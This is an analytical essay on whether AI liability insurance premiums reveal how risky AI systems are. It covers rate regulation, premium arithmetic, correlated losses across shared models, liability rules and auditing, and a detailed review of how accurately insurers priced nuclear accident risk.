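Most insurance quotes go only to the applicant and its broker, and rival developers have no general right to see them. A large developer can also insure its risks through a captive, an insurance company that it owns. The premium then stays within the corporate group, and outsiders may never learn of it.

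According to Claims Journal's *Demystifying Specialty, Wholesale, Surplus Lines and Specialty-Admitted Insurance*, many US states require insurers that cover property damage and liability to file their rates with a regulator and get approval before they sell a product. WSIA (2019), a trade association for specialist insurers, says one purpose of the rules is to make comparison easy.

A filed rate is usually a formula, so it does not reveal what a particular customer pays. But it could show the public how much an insurer thinks a safety practice is worth, which a single premium cannot. For example, a filing might show that an insurer charges AI vendors a base rate for each million dollars of sales and takes off 10% if they repeat their red-teaming every quarter.

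These rules apply to admitted insurers, which hold a full licence in the state. Unusual risks often go instead to surplus lines insurers, which states allow because admitted insurers do not offer every kind or amount of cover. NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators, says surplus lines insurers are generally free from regulation of their rates and policy wording, and the law firm Locke Lord writes that there is "almost no rate and form regulation" of them. Insurance Journal's *20 Things to Know About Surplus Lines Insurance in 2020* (2020) says that most states with surplus lines associations require the policy itself to be filed. This gives an official body a record of the policy but does not amount to publishing its price.

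Few insurers will sell broad cyber policies unless they can set their own rates and wording, according to an interview from the CPCU Society, an insurance professional body. AI liability is newer and at least as hard to price, so insurers will probably sell much of that cover in the same lightly regulated market as cyber insurance. The companies whose risks are hardest to judge would then have some of the least visible prices.

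Traded prices are much more public. Anyone can look up a company's share price or the odds on a prediction market, where people bet on future events, and everyone knows that others can do the same. A catastrophe bond, whose investors lose their money if a defined disaster happens, could also put a market price on the risk of an AI disaster.

Insurers could make their prices more visible by publishing an average rate for, say, $1 million of cover for a customer-service agent. The industry could then see whether insurers were becoming more worried, but not which products worried them. A certificate identifies the product, and companies advertise their certificates, as Lovable did when it announced its own to corporate buyers. But a certificate shows only that an agent passed, not how easily.

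### A shared number without shared reasons

A vendor cannot tell from its premium alone what to fix, and neither could outsiders if the premium were published. Everyone would know that one agent costs $90,000 a year to insure and another $10,000, but the reasons for the difference would not be common knowledge.

Kvist's example of Florence Nightingale involves common knowledge of why patients were dying. Staff could have learned from a published price for insuring a hospital that patients were dying, but not what to clean.

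*The Wisdom of a Confused Crowd* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2019) studies what happens when people who explain the world differently share their probabilities. In the paper's theory, everyone reasons correctly from the factors they consider relevant and ignores the rest. Unless the differences between their explanations are trivial, exchanging beliefs does not lead them to agree. The probability that someone with the correct explanation would give can also lie outside the range of their estimates, so no average of them could equal it.

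An estimate can become common knowledge and still be badly wrong, as a small example built on their simplest case shows. Suppose an AI system causes a disaster if, and only if, it has both a dangerous skill and access to the equipment it would need. Each condition has a 50% chance of holding, independently of the other. A software expert thinks only the skill matters, knows from past records that systems with the skill cause disasters half the time, and finds that this system has it. A security expert thinks only access matters, has learned the same about access, and finds that this system has access. Both experts announce a 50% chance of disaster, and neither changes that estimate after hearing the other's, because each considers the other's evidence irrelevant. An insurer that averages the two estimates also gets 50%, and that figure becomes common knowledge, even though both conditions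 hold and the disaster is certain.

Mailath and Samuelson also found that people's beliefs come close together if their explanations have enough in common, even if each explanation includes some strange ideas. They found that the average of those beliefs can be close to the right answer if the group has enough information between them. Both outcomes are more likely for common AI failures than for disasters, because frequent insurance claims gradually show which explanations work.

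### Giving a public number too much weight

A price that everyone can see may also have too much influence. Morris and Shin (2002) analysed this possibility in *Social Value of Public Information* with central banks in mind, but their model fits AI developers too.

Suppose each developer has to decide how cautious to be. It has its own test results, and it can see a published premium. Both are imperfect guides to the true risk. The developer wants its caution to match the true risk, but it also wants to stay close to what other developers do, perhaps because customers avoid a company that is much slower than its rivals. Call the weight on staying close to the others *r*, which is between 0 and 1. Let *α* be the precision of the public signal and *β* the precision of each developer's private one, where precision is one divided by the variance of the error. The developer then gives the public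 signal a weight of

*α* / (*α* + *β*(1 − *r*))

If the signals are equally precise, each should get a weight of one half. But if *r* is 0.75, the developer gives the premium a weight of 0.8 and its own tests 0.2. This is rational because the developer knows that the others have seen the premium but doesn't know their test results, so the premium is a better guide to what they will do. Any error in the premium therefore affects everybody's decisions more than it should.

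In the model, one developer's gain from being close to the others is another's loss, so society as a whole benefits only when caution matches the true risk. If *r* stays at 0.75 and the average squared error in developers' caution is 1 without a public signal, adding one with an eighth of the private signal's precision raises the error to 1.33. The error is back to 1 when the public signal has half the private signal's precision, and it is 0.68 when the two are equally precise. An imprecise public signal can therefore be worse than none. Morris and Shin add that people who rely less on private information have less reason to acquire it. A published premium might therefore lead developers to do less testing of their own.

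Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, argued that the model in fact supports openness. Making the public signal more precise can do harm only if it is less than one eighth as precise as the private signal, and even then only for some values of *r*. Central banks spend far more on economic data than any private firm does, so their information is very unlikely to be that poor. Morris, Shin and Tong accepted these conclusions in their reply, but pointed out that when *r* is close to 1, a public signal has to be almost as precise as the private one to be better than no public signal.

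Svensson's defence is less reassuring for AI insurance, because the developer usually knows much more than the insurer. A frontier developer can study its model for months, with full access to the model's internals and training records, while an underwriter may have a questionnaire and a few weeks of outside tests. An early premium for frontier risk could well be less than one eighth as precise as the developer's own estimate. For a small vendor that has never tested its product, the premium would probably be the better guide.

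Morris and colleagues also raised the problem of shared errors. In their example, a central bank can publish its best estimate or a rougher one with twice the variance. The best estimate partly repeats a mistake that private firms have already made, while the rougher one is independent. The average squared error is about 0.39 if the bank publishes its best estimate and 0.35 if it publishes the rougher one. But Svensson noted that the best estimate does better if the bank's version of the shared mistake is only half as large. A similar problem could arise in insurance if insurers and developers all relied on AIUC-1, because developers would then mistake the premium for independent evidence.

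James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, found that Morris and Shin's conclusions become much stronger when a central bank can also act on the economy directly. Other economists reached results more favourable to public information by assuming that society benefits when people coordinate. That assumption fits the two companies deciding whether to release, since both are better off if they delay together. A rough public warning could therefore help them, even though the same warning would do harm in Morris and Shin's model.

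### What standard disclosures would add

If readers need reasons as well as a number, developers could publish the reasons. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) propose standardised disclosures as the foundation for four market mechanisms: insurance, auditing, procurement rules and investors' checks on companies. The disclosures they consider include how a company acquires its data, how it intends its models to behave, how well it can interpret them, and how it tests them against attacks. They do not think markets alone can protect the public.

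Standard reports would make it easier for insurers to compare applicants, and would let outsiders check whether a high premium followed from bad test results. They would also help in the case of the two experts who each considered only half of the problem. A report that listed both the system's skills and its access to equipment would give the necessary evidence to readers who understood how the two were connected. The experts themselves might not change their minds, since each could still ignore half of the report.

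Tomei and colleagues represent the value of an AI investment to a company as

*E* − *λσ*

where *E* is the expected return, *σ* is the uncertainty of the return, and *λ* is how much the company dislikes uncertainty. Suppose two companies read the same disclosures about an AI product and agree that *E* is $10 million and *σ* is $4 million. If *λ* is 0.5 for one and 2 for the other, the product is worth $8 million to the first and $2 million to the second. Disclosure can bring their estimates together without bringing their decisions together. The formula also counts only the company's own returns unless somebody adds the harm to others, as Tomei and colleagues acknowledge. A disclosure designed for investors could therefore make a company's financial risk very clear while leaving out most of the risk to the public.

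Detailed reports could help attackers as well as competitors. Tomei and colleagues suggest audits as a compromise, since an auditor can examine confidential material without publishing it. The public would then learn only the auditor's conclusion and perhaps a summary of the evidence, so it would again matter who pays the auditor.

More disclosure can even reduce the protection that insurance offers. Morris and Shin cite a 1971 paper by Jack Hirshleifer, who showed that public information can do harm by removing chances to insure. Suppose a hundred vendors don't know whether their agents are safe or dangerous, and half of the agents are dangerous. A safe agent has expected losses of $10,000 a year and a dangerous one $90,000. Before anyone tests the agents, each vendor can buy cover for about $50,000. Once the results are public, insurers charge vendors with dangerous agents $90,000, and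 those vendors can no longer insure against the risk that their agent is dangerous. People who want insurance to make AI safer should accept this, because the extra $40,000 gives a vendor a reason to fix its agent. But some vendors may prefer not to find out whether their agent is dangerous, and a voluntary disclosure scheme would allow that.

Readers can trust a favorable report more if they know that an insurer has examined it and charged a low premium, because an insurer misled by the report would have to pay the resulting claims. For this, readers need to see both the report and the premium.

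## What an insurance premium measures

A low premium is good evidence that an AI system is safe only if premiums depend mainly on how dangerous the system is. Premiums also have to cover the insurer's running costs and a return for its investors, which can make up most of the price when losses are rare and very large.

### From expected loss to premium

Insurers price policies in many ways, but a simple formula contains the parts that matter here:

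premium = (expected insured loss + cost of capital) / (1 − expense share)

The expected insured loss is the probability of a claim multiplied by what the insurer would pay. The cost of capital is the yearly return that investors demand on the money the insurer keeps ready for bad years. The expense share is the fraction of the premium spent on salaries, brokers' commissions and other running costs. An insurer that doubts its estimates can add a charge for uncertainty to the expected loss and the cost of capital. Insurers call the part of the premium above the expected insured loss the loading.

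Suppose a developer buys a policy with a $100 million limit against an accident that would use up the whole limit, and expenses take 25% of the premium. If the accident has a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected insured loss is $1 million. With a capital cost of $8 million, the premium is $9 million divided by 0.75, or $12.0 million. If the probability doubles to 2%, the premium rises by only 11%, to $13.3 million. With a capital cost of $0.2 million, the same change in probability raises the premium by 83%.

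| Yearly probability of the accident | Premium if capital costs $8 million | Premium if capital costs $0.2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $12.0 million | $1.6 million |
| 2% | $13.3 million | $2.9 million |

The cost of capital depends on whether customers are likely to have losses at the same time. Suppose an insurer sells 200 of these policies, each with a 1% chance of a claim in a year, and its investors want an 8% annual return. If the accidents are unrelated, the insurer expects two claims a year and will get more than seven only about once in a thousand years. It needs $700 million to pay seven claims. Premiums already include $200 million for the expected claims, so investors have to provide the other $500 million. That is $2.5 million per policy, which costs $0.2 million a year at 8%. But if a single fault would hit all 200 customers, investors have to provide nearly $100 million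 per policy, which costs about $8 million a year.

An insurer facing the shared fault needs that money whether the fault has a 1% or a 2% chance of occurring, so its largest cost stays the same when the probability doubles. If the accidents were unrelated, doubling the probability would slightly increase the capital needed, and the premium would be closer to $3.0 million than $2.9 million.

A premium rise from $12.0 million to $13.3 million therefore doesn't show that the system has become more dangerous. The premium would have risen by the same amount if investors had asked for 9% instead of 8%, or if the insurer had added $1 million for uncertainty. A new test could bring the premium back down by making the insurer more confident, without making the system any safer.

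A developer that halves its risk from 2% to 1% saves $1.3 million in premium whether or not losses are correlated, provided that the insurer notices. Correlated losses mainly make it harder for outsiders to pick out that $1.3 million from a much larger sum that has little to do with how safe the developer is.

*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) simulates companies deciding whether to adopt AI and builds its premiums from similar parts. It uses an overall pricing multiplier of 2.95 to account for severe losses, expenses and capital, and tests values from 2.65 to 3.25. It also includes a factor of 2.56 for catastrophic losses. These are simulation settings rather than market measurements, but they show how far assumptions about the worst losses can raise a price above the ordinary expected loss.

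### Harm that the premium leaves out

Suppose two AI systems each have a 1% chance a year of causing an accident. The first system's accident would do $100 million of damage and the second's would do $10 billion. If both developers buy $100 million of cover from the insurer in the example, both pay $12.0 million, because the insurer would pay out the same amount for either accident. The other $9.9 billion of possible damage has no effect on the price. The premium can also leave out small losses, since policyholders usually pay the first part of each loss themselves.

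Even for harm within the limit, people can judge a system's danger from its premium only under certain conditions. The policy must cover the harm, and someone must be liable for it. People must notice the losses and trace them to the AI system. The insurer must be able to check how safe the buyer is. Customers must be unlikely to suffer losses at the same time, or capital must be plentiful. Insurers that set wrong prices must lose money or business soon enough to make them correct those prices.

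### Someone must be liable

A premium leaves out any harm that the policy excludes. It can also leave out harm that the policy appears to cover, because a liability insurer pays only what the policyholder legally owes. Suppose a coding agent does $10 million of damage to other people in an average year, but the victims can prove that the vendor was at fault for only a fifth of it. The expected insured loss is then $2 million. If a court ruling made fault easier to prove, the premium could rise several times over even though the agent had not changed.

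Mark Geistfeld's *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* discusses this difficulty. Many legal scholars think AI decisions are so opaque that victims will usually be unable to prove negligence or a defect. They therefore favour strict liability, under which a company that sells AI pays for the harm the AI causes even if the company was careful. Strict liability would bring the coding agent's expected insured loss much closer to $10 million.

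Geistfeld objects that strict liability would make people pay for overlapping insurance. A patient injured by a medical AI system may already have health insurance that covers the treatment. If the vendor must also insure against the injury, it passes the cost on in its prices. Strict liability could then leave people worse off unless it improved AI safety enough to justify the extra expense. The objection is weaker when the injured party has no insurance of its own, such as an uninsured small firm that has lost its records.

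Contracts can also keep a developer's premium from reflecting the risk its model creates. CSIS quotes OpenAI's standard business terms, which limit OpenAI's total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Suppose a hospital pays $200,000 a year for a model whose mistakes cost it $5 million. Under such terms, the hospital could recover at most $200,000 from the developer. The other $4.8 million might affect the hospital's premium but not the developer's, even if the fault was entirely in the model.

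A company can reduce its liability without reducing harm. Trout reports that some cyber insurers have provided lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, because a written report might become evidence of negligence. The insurer may save money, but the company does not learn how to prevent the next breach. For AI catastrophes, Trout favours a rule that does not require victims to prove negligence, so that insurers would concentrate on preventing accidents instead of arguing about blame.

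### Losses that people notice and trace to AI

Suppose an AI hiring tool wrongly rejects thousands of older applicants. None of them can tell that the others were treated the same way, so nobody sues, and the insurer receives no claims and sees no reason to charge more. Or suppose an AI agent introduces a security flaw that leads to a data breach two years later. The insurer would probably record the breach as a cyber claim, which would tend to raise the price of cyber insurance and leave the price of AI insurance too low.

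Insurers often do not know enough about their customers to avoid such mistakes. According to CSIS, a 2025 survey of 144 Lloyd's market participants found that insurers could not always tell whether a customer used AI in its ordinary business, and collected little information about it when assessing applications.

The problem may be worse for AI than it was for cyber insurance. Tomo Asaka of the insurer Tokio Marine points out that outsiders can judge many cyber risks from public data, whereas most AI runs inside companies, where outsiders cannot see it. Asaka's contribution appears in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a report for the Geneva Association, an international association of insurers.

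CSIS recommends a national database of AI incidents, modelled on the one American aviation uses to collect reports of safety problems. It could help insurers learn about failures and near misses that never lead to a claim. It would do less for the rejected job applicants, because people can only report failures they notice.

### Checking how safe the buyer is

If an insurer can't judge how carefully a company uses AI, it has to rely on cruder information. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* estimates a company's losses from recent losses in its industry, a multiplier for its AI vendor and how heavily the company relies on AI. None of these inputs measures the company's own safeguards.

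Crude pricing can still be profitable. Trout notes that cyber insurers have kept their overall loss ratio, the share of premiums they pay out in claims, under control with the help of indicators such as company size and economic sector. Premiums based on such indicators also rise as a company uses AI more, which may discourage excessive use. But suppose two vendors' agents each handle a million conversations a month, and one vendor's agent leaks data ten times as often as the other's. If both vendors pay the same premium, it reflects how much their agents are used but not which agent is safer.

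Jia and colleagues found a sign of adverse selection in a survey of 600 people in six countries who help choose their companies' insurance. Companies that used generative AI more often, or had suffered severe failures with it, showed more demand for cover. This does not prove that careless companies want insurance more, because a frequent user has more to lose however careful it is, and a company that has suffered a severe failure may have fixed the cause.

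Direct testing works better when an AI system has a narrow job. The reinsurer Munich Re has experts examine an AI model and bases its price partly on the model's error rate. CSIS describes a mortgage-screening tool that Munich Re evaluated before insuring its performance. An insurer can run thousands of old mortgage applications through such a tool and count the mistakes. Asaka thinks it is extremely difficult to anticipate everything that could go wrong with a general-purpose language model, because people can ask it almost anything. A developer may also update the model after the insurer has tested it.

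### Outside audits and the White House accord

Outside auditors could examine general-purpose models in more depth than an insurer's questionnaire allows. A September 2026 White House accord makes such audits more likely at some of the companies best able to do without insurance. Duball describes the accord as a four-point plan centred on independent audits and strong internal controls (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Mascellino (2026) reports that it is voluntary and also covers oversight by company boards (*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

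In December, the White House announced deadlines for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, with January deadlines for control standards and board reviews.

The accord gives each company a public promise from the others that outsiders will examine them too. It will help insurers only if they can see the auditors' findings, or at least a detailed summary. An audit confirming that a developer tests every model before release and that its board reads the results would be useful to an underwriter, but it would not show whether the yearly chance of a serious accident is 1% or 2%. Auditors who test the models themselves could provide better evidence, especially about common failures.

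The accord has an old problem: the companies hire the auditors, who therefore depend for their fees on the firms they examine. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai has a commercial interest in the answer because he runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, but insurers need to ask the same question before they give a discount for a clean report. Insurers could also repeat some of the tests or choose the auditors themselves.

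### When thousands of customers share a model

Most AI applications run on a small number of models, so insurers have good reason to fear correlated losses. According to CSIS, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could not afford an AI provider's mistake "that ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". A single defect in a shared model could cause losses at unrelated businesses on the same day, for example by leading a hospital's assistant to give bad medical advice and a bank's assistant to give bad financial advice.

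Insurers already deal with hurricanes, which damage thousands of houses at once, but *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) argues that shared AI models are harder to insure. A hurricane is an outside event that everyone can identify, and losses rise with physical quantities such as wind speed, so insurers and reinsurers can base contracts on the event or the measurements. A faulty update that makes a model invent answers to one kind of question is harder to identify, and its losses don't rise with any comparable physical quantity. Losses could also come from a security flaw in the software that runs the model, or from a regulator's decision to take the model off the market.

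Insuring customers in different regions also offers less protection against AI losses. A storm in Florida does not damage houses in Japan, so a reinsurer can cover both places and expect to pay for only one disaster at a time. But companies in Florida and Japan may use the same AI model, so one fault could cause losses in both places. Other software carries a similar risk. CSIS cites the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, in which one company's product disrupted customers in many industries.

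Spreading customers across more models would lower the premium. Suppose the 200 customers in the earlier example were divided equally among ten models, and each model had an independent 1% chance of failing all its customers. The insurer would need about $19 million of capital per policy to meet its claims in all but one year in a thousand. The premium would be about $3.4 million, compared with $12.0 million if all the customers used one model. The saving would be smaller if the ten models had similar weaknesses, perhaps because their developers used similar data and methods.

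Charging for shared risk can also make the premium a misleading guide to which model is safer. An insurer with 150 customers on a popular model and five on an obscure one has good reason to charge the next customer more for using the popular model. The extra charge accurately measures how much that customer adds to the insurer's risk, but not how often the model fails. The model may be popular because it is safer, in which case a vendor that compared the two quotes might switch to the more dangerous model to save money.

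*Underwriting the Agent Economy* judges that the risk of one fault hitting many policyholders is currently low, or manageable through exclusions, but expects it to grow quickly as companies depend more on a few providers and give AI more important tasks. Exclusions protect the insurer by leaving customers to bear these shared losses, which are the largest danger. The premium may then resemble one for unrelated accidents and become a better guide to ordinary failures.

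Plentiful capital could make the premium more informative without exclusions. If investors accepted a return of 1% on the $100 million behind each policy, the capital would cost $1 million instead of $8 million. Raising the probability of the accident from 1% to 2% would then raise the premium from $2.7 million to $4.0 million, a 50% increase.

### Losing customers or going bankrupt

The usual reason for trusting insurers' prices is that insurers lose money when they get them wrong. An insurer that charges too much loses customers to a cheaper rival, and one that charges too little goes bankrupt, so the prices that remain should be about right.

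This argument is convincing for frequent losses. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 customer-service bots and thinks each has a 1% chance of a claim this year, when the true figure is 2%. It expects about 100 claims and gets about 200. If the claims are unrelated, bad luck is very unlikely to explain the difference, so the insurer discovers its mistake within a year and can correct the price.

An insurer that makes the same mistake about a rare disaster learns far more slowly. People who initially consider annual risks of 1% and 2% equally likely would need about 227 years without a disaster to favour 1% by ten to one. Until a disaster happens, accurate insurers lose customers to those that charge too little.

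Even after a disaster, bankruptcy doesn't reliably show which insurers misjudged the risk. An insurer that correctly charged for a 1% risk might go bankrupt from a loss in its third year, while a reckless competitor that insured a different developer stays in business. Bankruptcy also comes too late to help anyone who relied on the wrong price.

Policy limits weaken the threat of bankruptcy further. An insurer with $5 billion of capital can lose at most 2% of it on a policy with a $100 million limit, even if it charged far too little. Small limits are a sensible way to enter a new market, but the insurer will survive whether or not the price was right.

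The insurer could go bankrupt if it sold 200 such policies to customers who all used the same model. A fault in that model would then produce $20 billion in claims, and the insurer could pay only $5 billion. Its shareholders would not bear the other $15 billion, so they have little financial reason to charge for that part of the risk. Regulators try to prevent this by requiring insurers to hold enough capital, but to set the right amount for AI, they would need to know which customers share a model.

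Competition can also make prices less accurate because customers choose the lowest quote. Suppose a vendor's true expected loss is $50,000 a year and five insurers estimate it independently. Their estimates are right on average, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $15,000. The lowest of the five estimates will average about $32,600. With ten insurers, it will average about $26,900. The insurer that wins the customer tends to be the one that most underestimated the risk, which economists call the winner's curse.

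Experienced insurers add a margin to allow for the winner's curse. Others learn to do so from frequent claims, but they have much less opportunity to learn when losses are rare. Trout thinks a similar curse probably affects AI developers, because the company most willing to race ahead is likely to underestimate the worst risks the most. If that company buys cover from the most optimistic insurer, both the buyer and the seller of the policy will have underestimated the risk.

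The threat of losing customers also only partly deters insurers from overcharging, because a rival needs some reason to believe the risk is lower before it undercuts them. If all the insurers rely on the same pessimistic report, they may all overcharge, and customers who go without cover generate no claims data that could show the report is wrong.

An insurer can avoid both punishments by refusing to sell AI cover until better data exist. But insurers get claims data only from policies they sell, so each would prefer to let its rivals take the early losses and then learn from their claims. Jia and colleagues urge insurers to start with scenario models and small trial products instead of waiting for perfect data. Trout adds that every new risk begins without a record of losses, and that testing a working AI system is much cheaper than stress-testing a nuclear power station. Trout considers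 the speed of change in AI a more serious problem, because claims caused by last year's model may not predict those caused by its successor.

Small trials give insurers information mainly about small losses. If a policy pays at most $1 million, an insurer can learn a great deal about misquoted refunds from a few thousand claims, but little about how often an AI system might do $10 billion of damage.

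### Berliner's nine criteria

Insurers judge whether they can cover a risk by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out in his 1982 book *Limits of Insurability of Risks*. Five concern the losses and what the insurer can know about them, two concern the market, and two concern society and the law. Jia and colleagues applied the criteria to generative AI and judged that it does not meet three of them under traditional insurance models.

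| Criterion | What insurers need | The difficulty with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses occur by chance, in a reasonably predictable pattern | Failures can be unforeseen, and tools for checking outputs are lacking |
| Maximum possible loss | The insurer can survive the worst case | Violated: a failure could disrupt many companies or a critical sector |
| Average loss | A typical claim is moderate | Violated: fines, lawsuits and damaged reputations can be very expensive |
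| Loss frequency | Losses happen often enough to estimate | Data are scarce, though frequency should be sufficient in the medium term |
| Information asymmetry | The buyer does not know far more than the insurer | Violated: insurers struggle to verify risks and safeguards |
| Adequate premiums | Premiums cover costs and customers can afford them | Extra charges for uncertainty may be too high for small companies |
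| Acceptable limits | The cover is large enough to be useful | Insurers may hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | The cover fits society's values | Some outputs are biased or harmful |
| Legal permissibility | The law allows the cover | Rules on AI, copyright and liability are still changing |

The three violated criteria all concern losses or information. A very large maximum loss raises the cost of capital, as in the example of the 200 customers. Jia and colleagues suggest that insurers could reduce the information asymmetry by examining customers' AI systems, much as a technical auditor would, before agreeing to cover them.

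The conclusion about average loss depends on which losses are grouped together. CSIS supports it with cases ranging from 812 Canadian dollars for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot to $1.5 billion for Anthropic's copyright settlement, and attributes them all to AI systems that confidently generate false content. But a copyright settlement is a different kind of loss from a chatbot's bad advice, and another of the cases, a $25 million loss at the engineering firm Arup, involved a fake video of its executives. An underwriter could price these risks separately, and the typical loss from chatbot mistakes might be quite stable.

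Jia and colleagues call their assessment "inherently subjective" and offer it as a basis for discussion. They also consider generative AI much harder to insure than traditional AI, which does narrower jobs such as classifying data or making predictions. *Insights*, an article in the actuarial magazine The Actuary, similarly attributes the difference to the losses generative AI can cause through unique, unforeseen interactions.

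A risk can meet Berliner's criteria and still have an uninformative premium, because the criteria are about whether insurers can sell cover and stay in business. An insurer worried about the maximum possible loss can lower its limit from $100 million to $5 million. This may solve the insurer's problem, but the premium then no longer reflects the part of a loss between $5 million and $100 million.

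## How well insurers have priced new and catastrophic risks

An insurer can charge the right amount in total while charging every customer the wrong amount. If half of its customers have expected losses of $10,000 each and the other half $90,000, a flat premium of $50,000 matches total expected claims. The insurer's shareholders can accept that, but individual prices must also be right if premiums are to indicate how safe each company is or reward it for taking care.

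In a December 2025 article, Trout compiled insurers' record on nuclear accidents, cyber attacks, terrorism and pandemics. Trout works for AIUC, which would benefit from a favourable verdict on insurers. The article openly describes several of the insurers' failures, but nuclear power, the most impressive success it describes, looks weaker in the original documents.

### Working backwards from nuclear premiums

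Trout reports that nuclear insurance premiums in a 1981 study implied about one serious accident in every 400 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. The latest official estimate at the time was one in 20,000, from the Reactor Safety Study completed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975. According to Trout, a 1992 review of accident data later showed that the insurers had been closer to the truth.

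The insurers never published these odds. Researchers inferred them from each premium by subtracting the share that paid for expenses and dividing the rest by the amount the insurer would have to pay.

Wood's *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* describes an early example. In 1973 Herbert Denenberg, Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, testified at a licensing hearing for the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. At the time, insurers charged $32,500 for the first $1 million of liability cover on a typical reactor, but only $1,000 for each million above $40 million, because large losses are less likely than small ones. Expenses took about 42% of the premium, which left $580 of each $1,000 to pay claims. An insurer that collects $580 a year against a possible payment of $1 million breaks even if it pays about once in 1,700 years, so Denenberg put the chance of an accident with losses above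 $40 million at 1 in 1,700 per reactor-year.

This method treats everything left after expenses as expected claims, so it ignores the cost of capital. The general manager of the nuclear insurance pools had said that no company would tie up its resources for less than $1,000 per million. The price of the top layers may therefore have been a minimum fee that had little to do with anyone's estimate of the risk. If half of the $580 went to cover the cost of capital, the implied odds would be about 1 in 3,400. Wood also notes that the method assumes insurers earned no more than normal profits, although they sold the cover through joint pools that had ample opportunity to keep prices high.

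Insurers settled the damage claims from the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island for $25 million. The 1973 premium for losses of that size implied odds of about 1 in 1,060 per reactor-year, but American reactors had operated for only about 500 reactor-years before the accident. Wood therefore judges that insurers had underestimated the odds by a factor of two.

The Rasmussen report's figures implied odds of 1 in 33,000 per reactor-year for the same amount of damage. At those odds, the chance of such an accident within 500 reactor-years was only 1.5%, compared with about 38% at the insurers' odds. One accident cannot establish a rate, but this one favours the insurers' figure over Rasmussen's by about 25 to one. This evidence applies only to moderate losses, because insurers offered at most $95 million of cover in 1973. Nobody could infer from their premiums how likely an accident costing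 billions was.

### Checking the figure of 1 in 400

The figure that Trout cites comes from Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981), in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*. The NRC had hired them to study whether electricity companies could insure one another against the cost of closing and cleaning up a reactor. They estimated the probability of a major loss from existing premiums with the formula

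*P* = *R* × *F* × (1 − *N*) / (*S* × *A*)

Here *P* is the yearly chance of a major loss at one reactor, *R* is the premium, *N* is the expense share and *S* is the average size of a major loss. *F* is the share of all claims that comes from major losses. *A* adjusts for other influences on the premium, such as the interest insurers earn before they pay claims and the refunds they give customers after years with few claims. For liability cover, the average premium was $380,000, *F* was 99%, *N* was 30%, and the higher of two estimates for *S* was $92.5 million. If *A* is 1, the formula gives a *P* of about 1 in 350.

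Chernick and colleagues then adjusted for interest and refunds and repeated the calculation for property cover, which pays for damage to the plant. The results ranged from about 1 in 220 to 1 in 620, and they chose 1 in 400 as a round figure. They also did the calculation for two insurers owned by the electricity companies, and got a far wider range, from 1 in 64 to 1 in 2,173, because the result depended on how much extra money the insurers planned to collect from members after an accident.

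The premiums in the study date from 1981, two years after Three Mile Island, so they can't show that nuclear pricing was accurate by the 1970s, as Trout uses the result to argue in a January 2026 essay. By February 1981, American commercial reactors of the usual type had had one accident in 517 reactor-years that permanently closed a reactor and left it heavily contaminated, or one in 416 counting only the larger reactors. An insurer could have reached 1 in 400 just by counting. Chernick and colleagues also used the Three Mile Island claims to estimate *F* and *S*, so the accident influenced their method as well as the premiums.

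The insurers and Rasmussen were also estimating different things. Rasmussen's 1 in 20,000 was the chance that a reactor core would melt, whereas insurers had to pay for any accident that led to large claims. Chernick and colleagues suggest that the Three Mile Island settlement may be a kind of cost that Rasmussen's team never tried to count. This difference probably does not explain the whole gap, since liability premiums were 20 to 60 times what Rasmussen's odds would have justified.

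*Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident* (Taylor 1992), the 1992 review, is an NRC staff report that Taylor sent to the commission's chairman. The staff estimated the chance that each recorded mishap would have led to core damage, then added up these chances for each year and divided by the number of reactor-years. The report does not mention insurers, so the comparison is Trout's own. Taylor was confident that the risk had fallen since the 1970s but warned that its absolute level "has large uncertainties". Three Mile Island accounts for nearly all of the 1979 total, so the review is not an independent check on premiums that insurers set after the same accident.

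The falling risk also weakens the claim that insurers were accurate. At a risk of 1 in 400 per reactor per year, a fleet of 100 reactors would have a serious accident every four years on average, but the United States had none in the four decades after Three Mile Island. The 1981 premiums may have been about right for the reactors of the 1970s but much too high as a forecast of later risk.

The 1973 premiums are better evidence for Trout's view than the 1981 ones, because insurers set them before the accident, when official opinion was far more optimistic. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, from the American Nuclear Society, recounts that in 1957 the government relied on a poll of experts, who put the chance of a worst-case accident at around one in a million per reactor-year. Officials admitted nobody knew the exact figure.

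| Estimate | What it measures | Chance per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Expert poll, 1957 | A worst-case accident | About 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Premiums, 1973 | About $25 million of damage to others | 1 in 1,060 |
| Rasmussen report, 1975 | A melted core | 1 in 20,000 |
| Premiums, 1981 | Roughly, an accident that closes a reactor for good | 1 in 400 |
| Accident record to February 1981 | An accident that closes a reactor for good | 1 in 416 to 1 in 517 |

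### What nuclear insurers collected, and from whom

Trout describes nuclear liability insurance as profitable, but property cover had a worse start. According to figures in Chernick and colleagues' study, the commercial pool collected $242 million in property premiums between 1957 and 1979 and spent $40 million of that on expenses. Three Mile Island alone then cost $300 million. Interest on two decades of premiums would have closed some of the gap, and the accident may have come early by chance. But in 1978, nobody could have told from the pool's accounts whether its healthy balance was due to accurate pricing or luck.

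Annual liability premiums for individual reactors ranged from about $273,000 to $750,000 in 1981. Chernick and colleagues attribute most of the variation to reactor size and the people and property nearby. Insurers should charge for both because they affect how much harm an accident would do, but neither measures how carefully the operator runs the plant.

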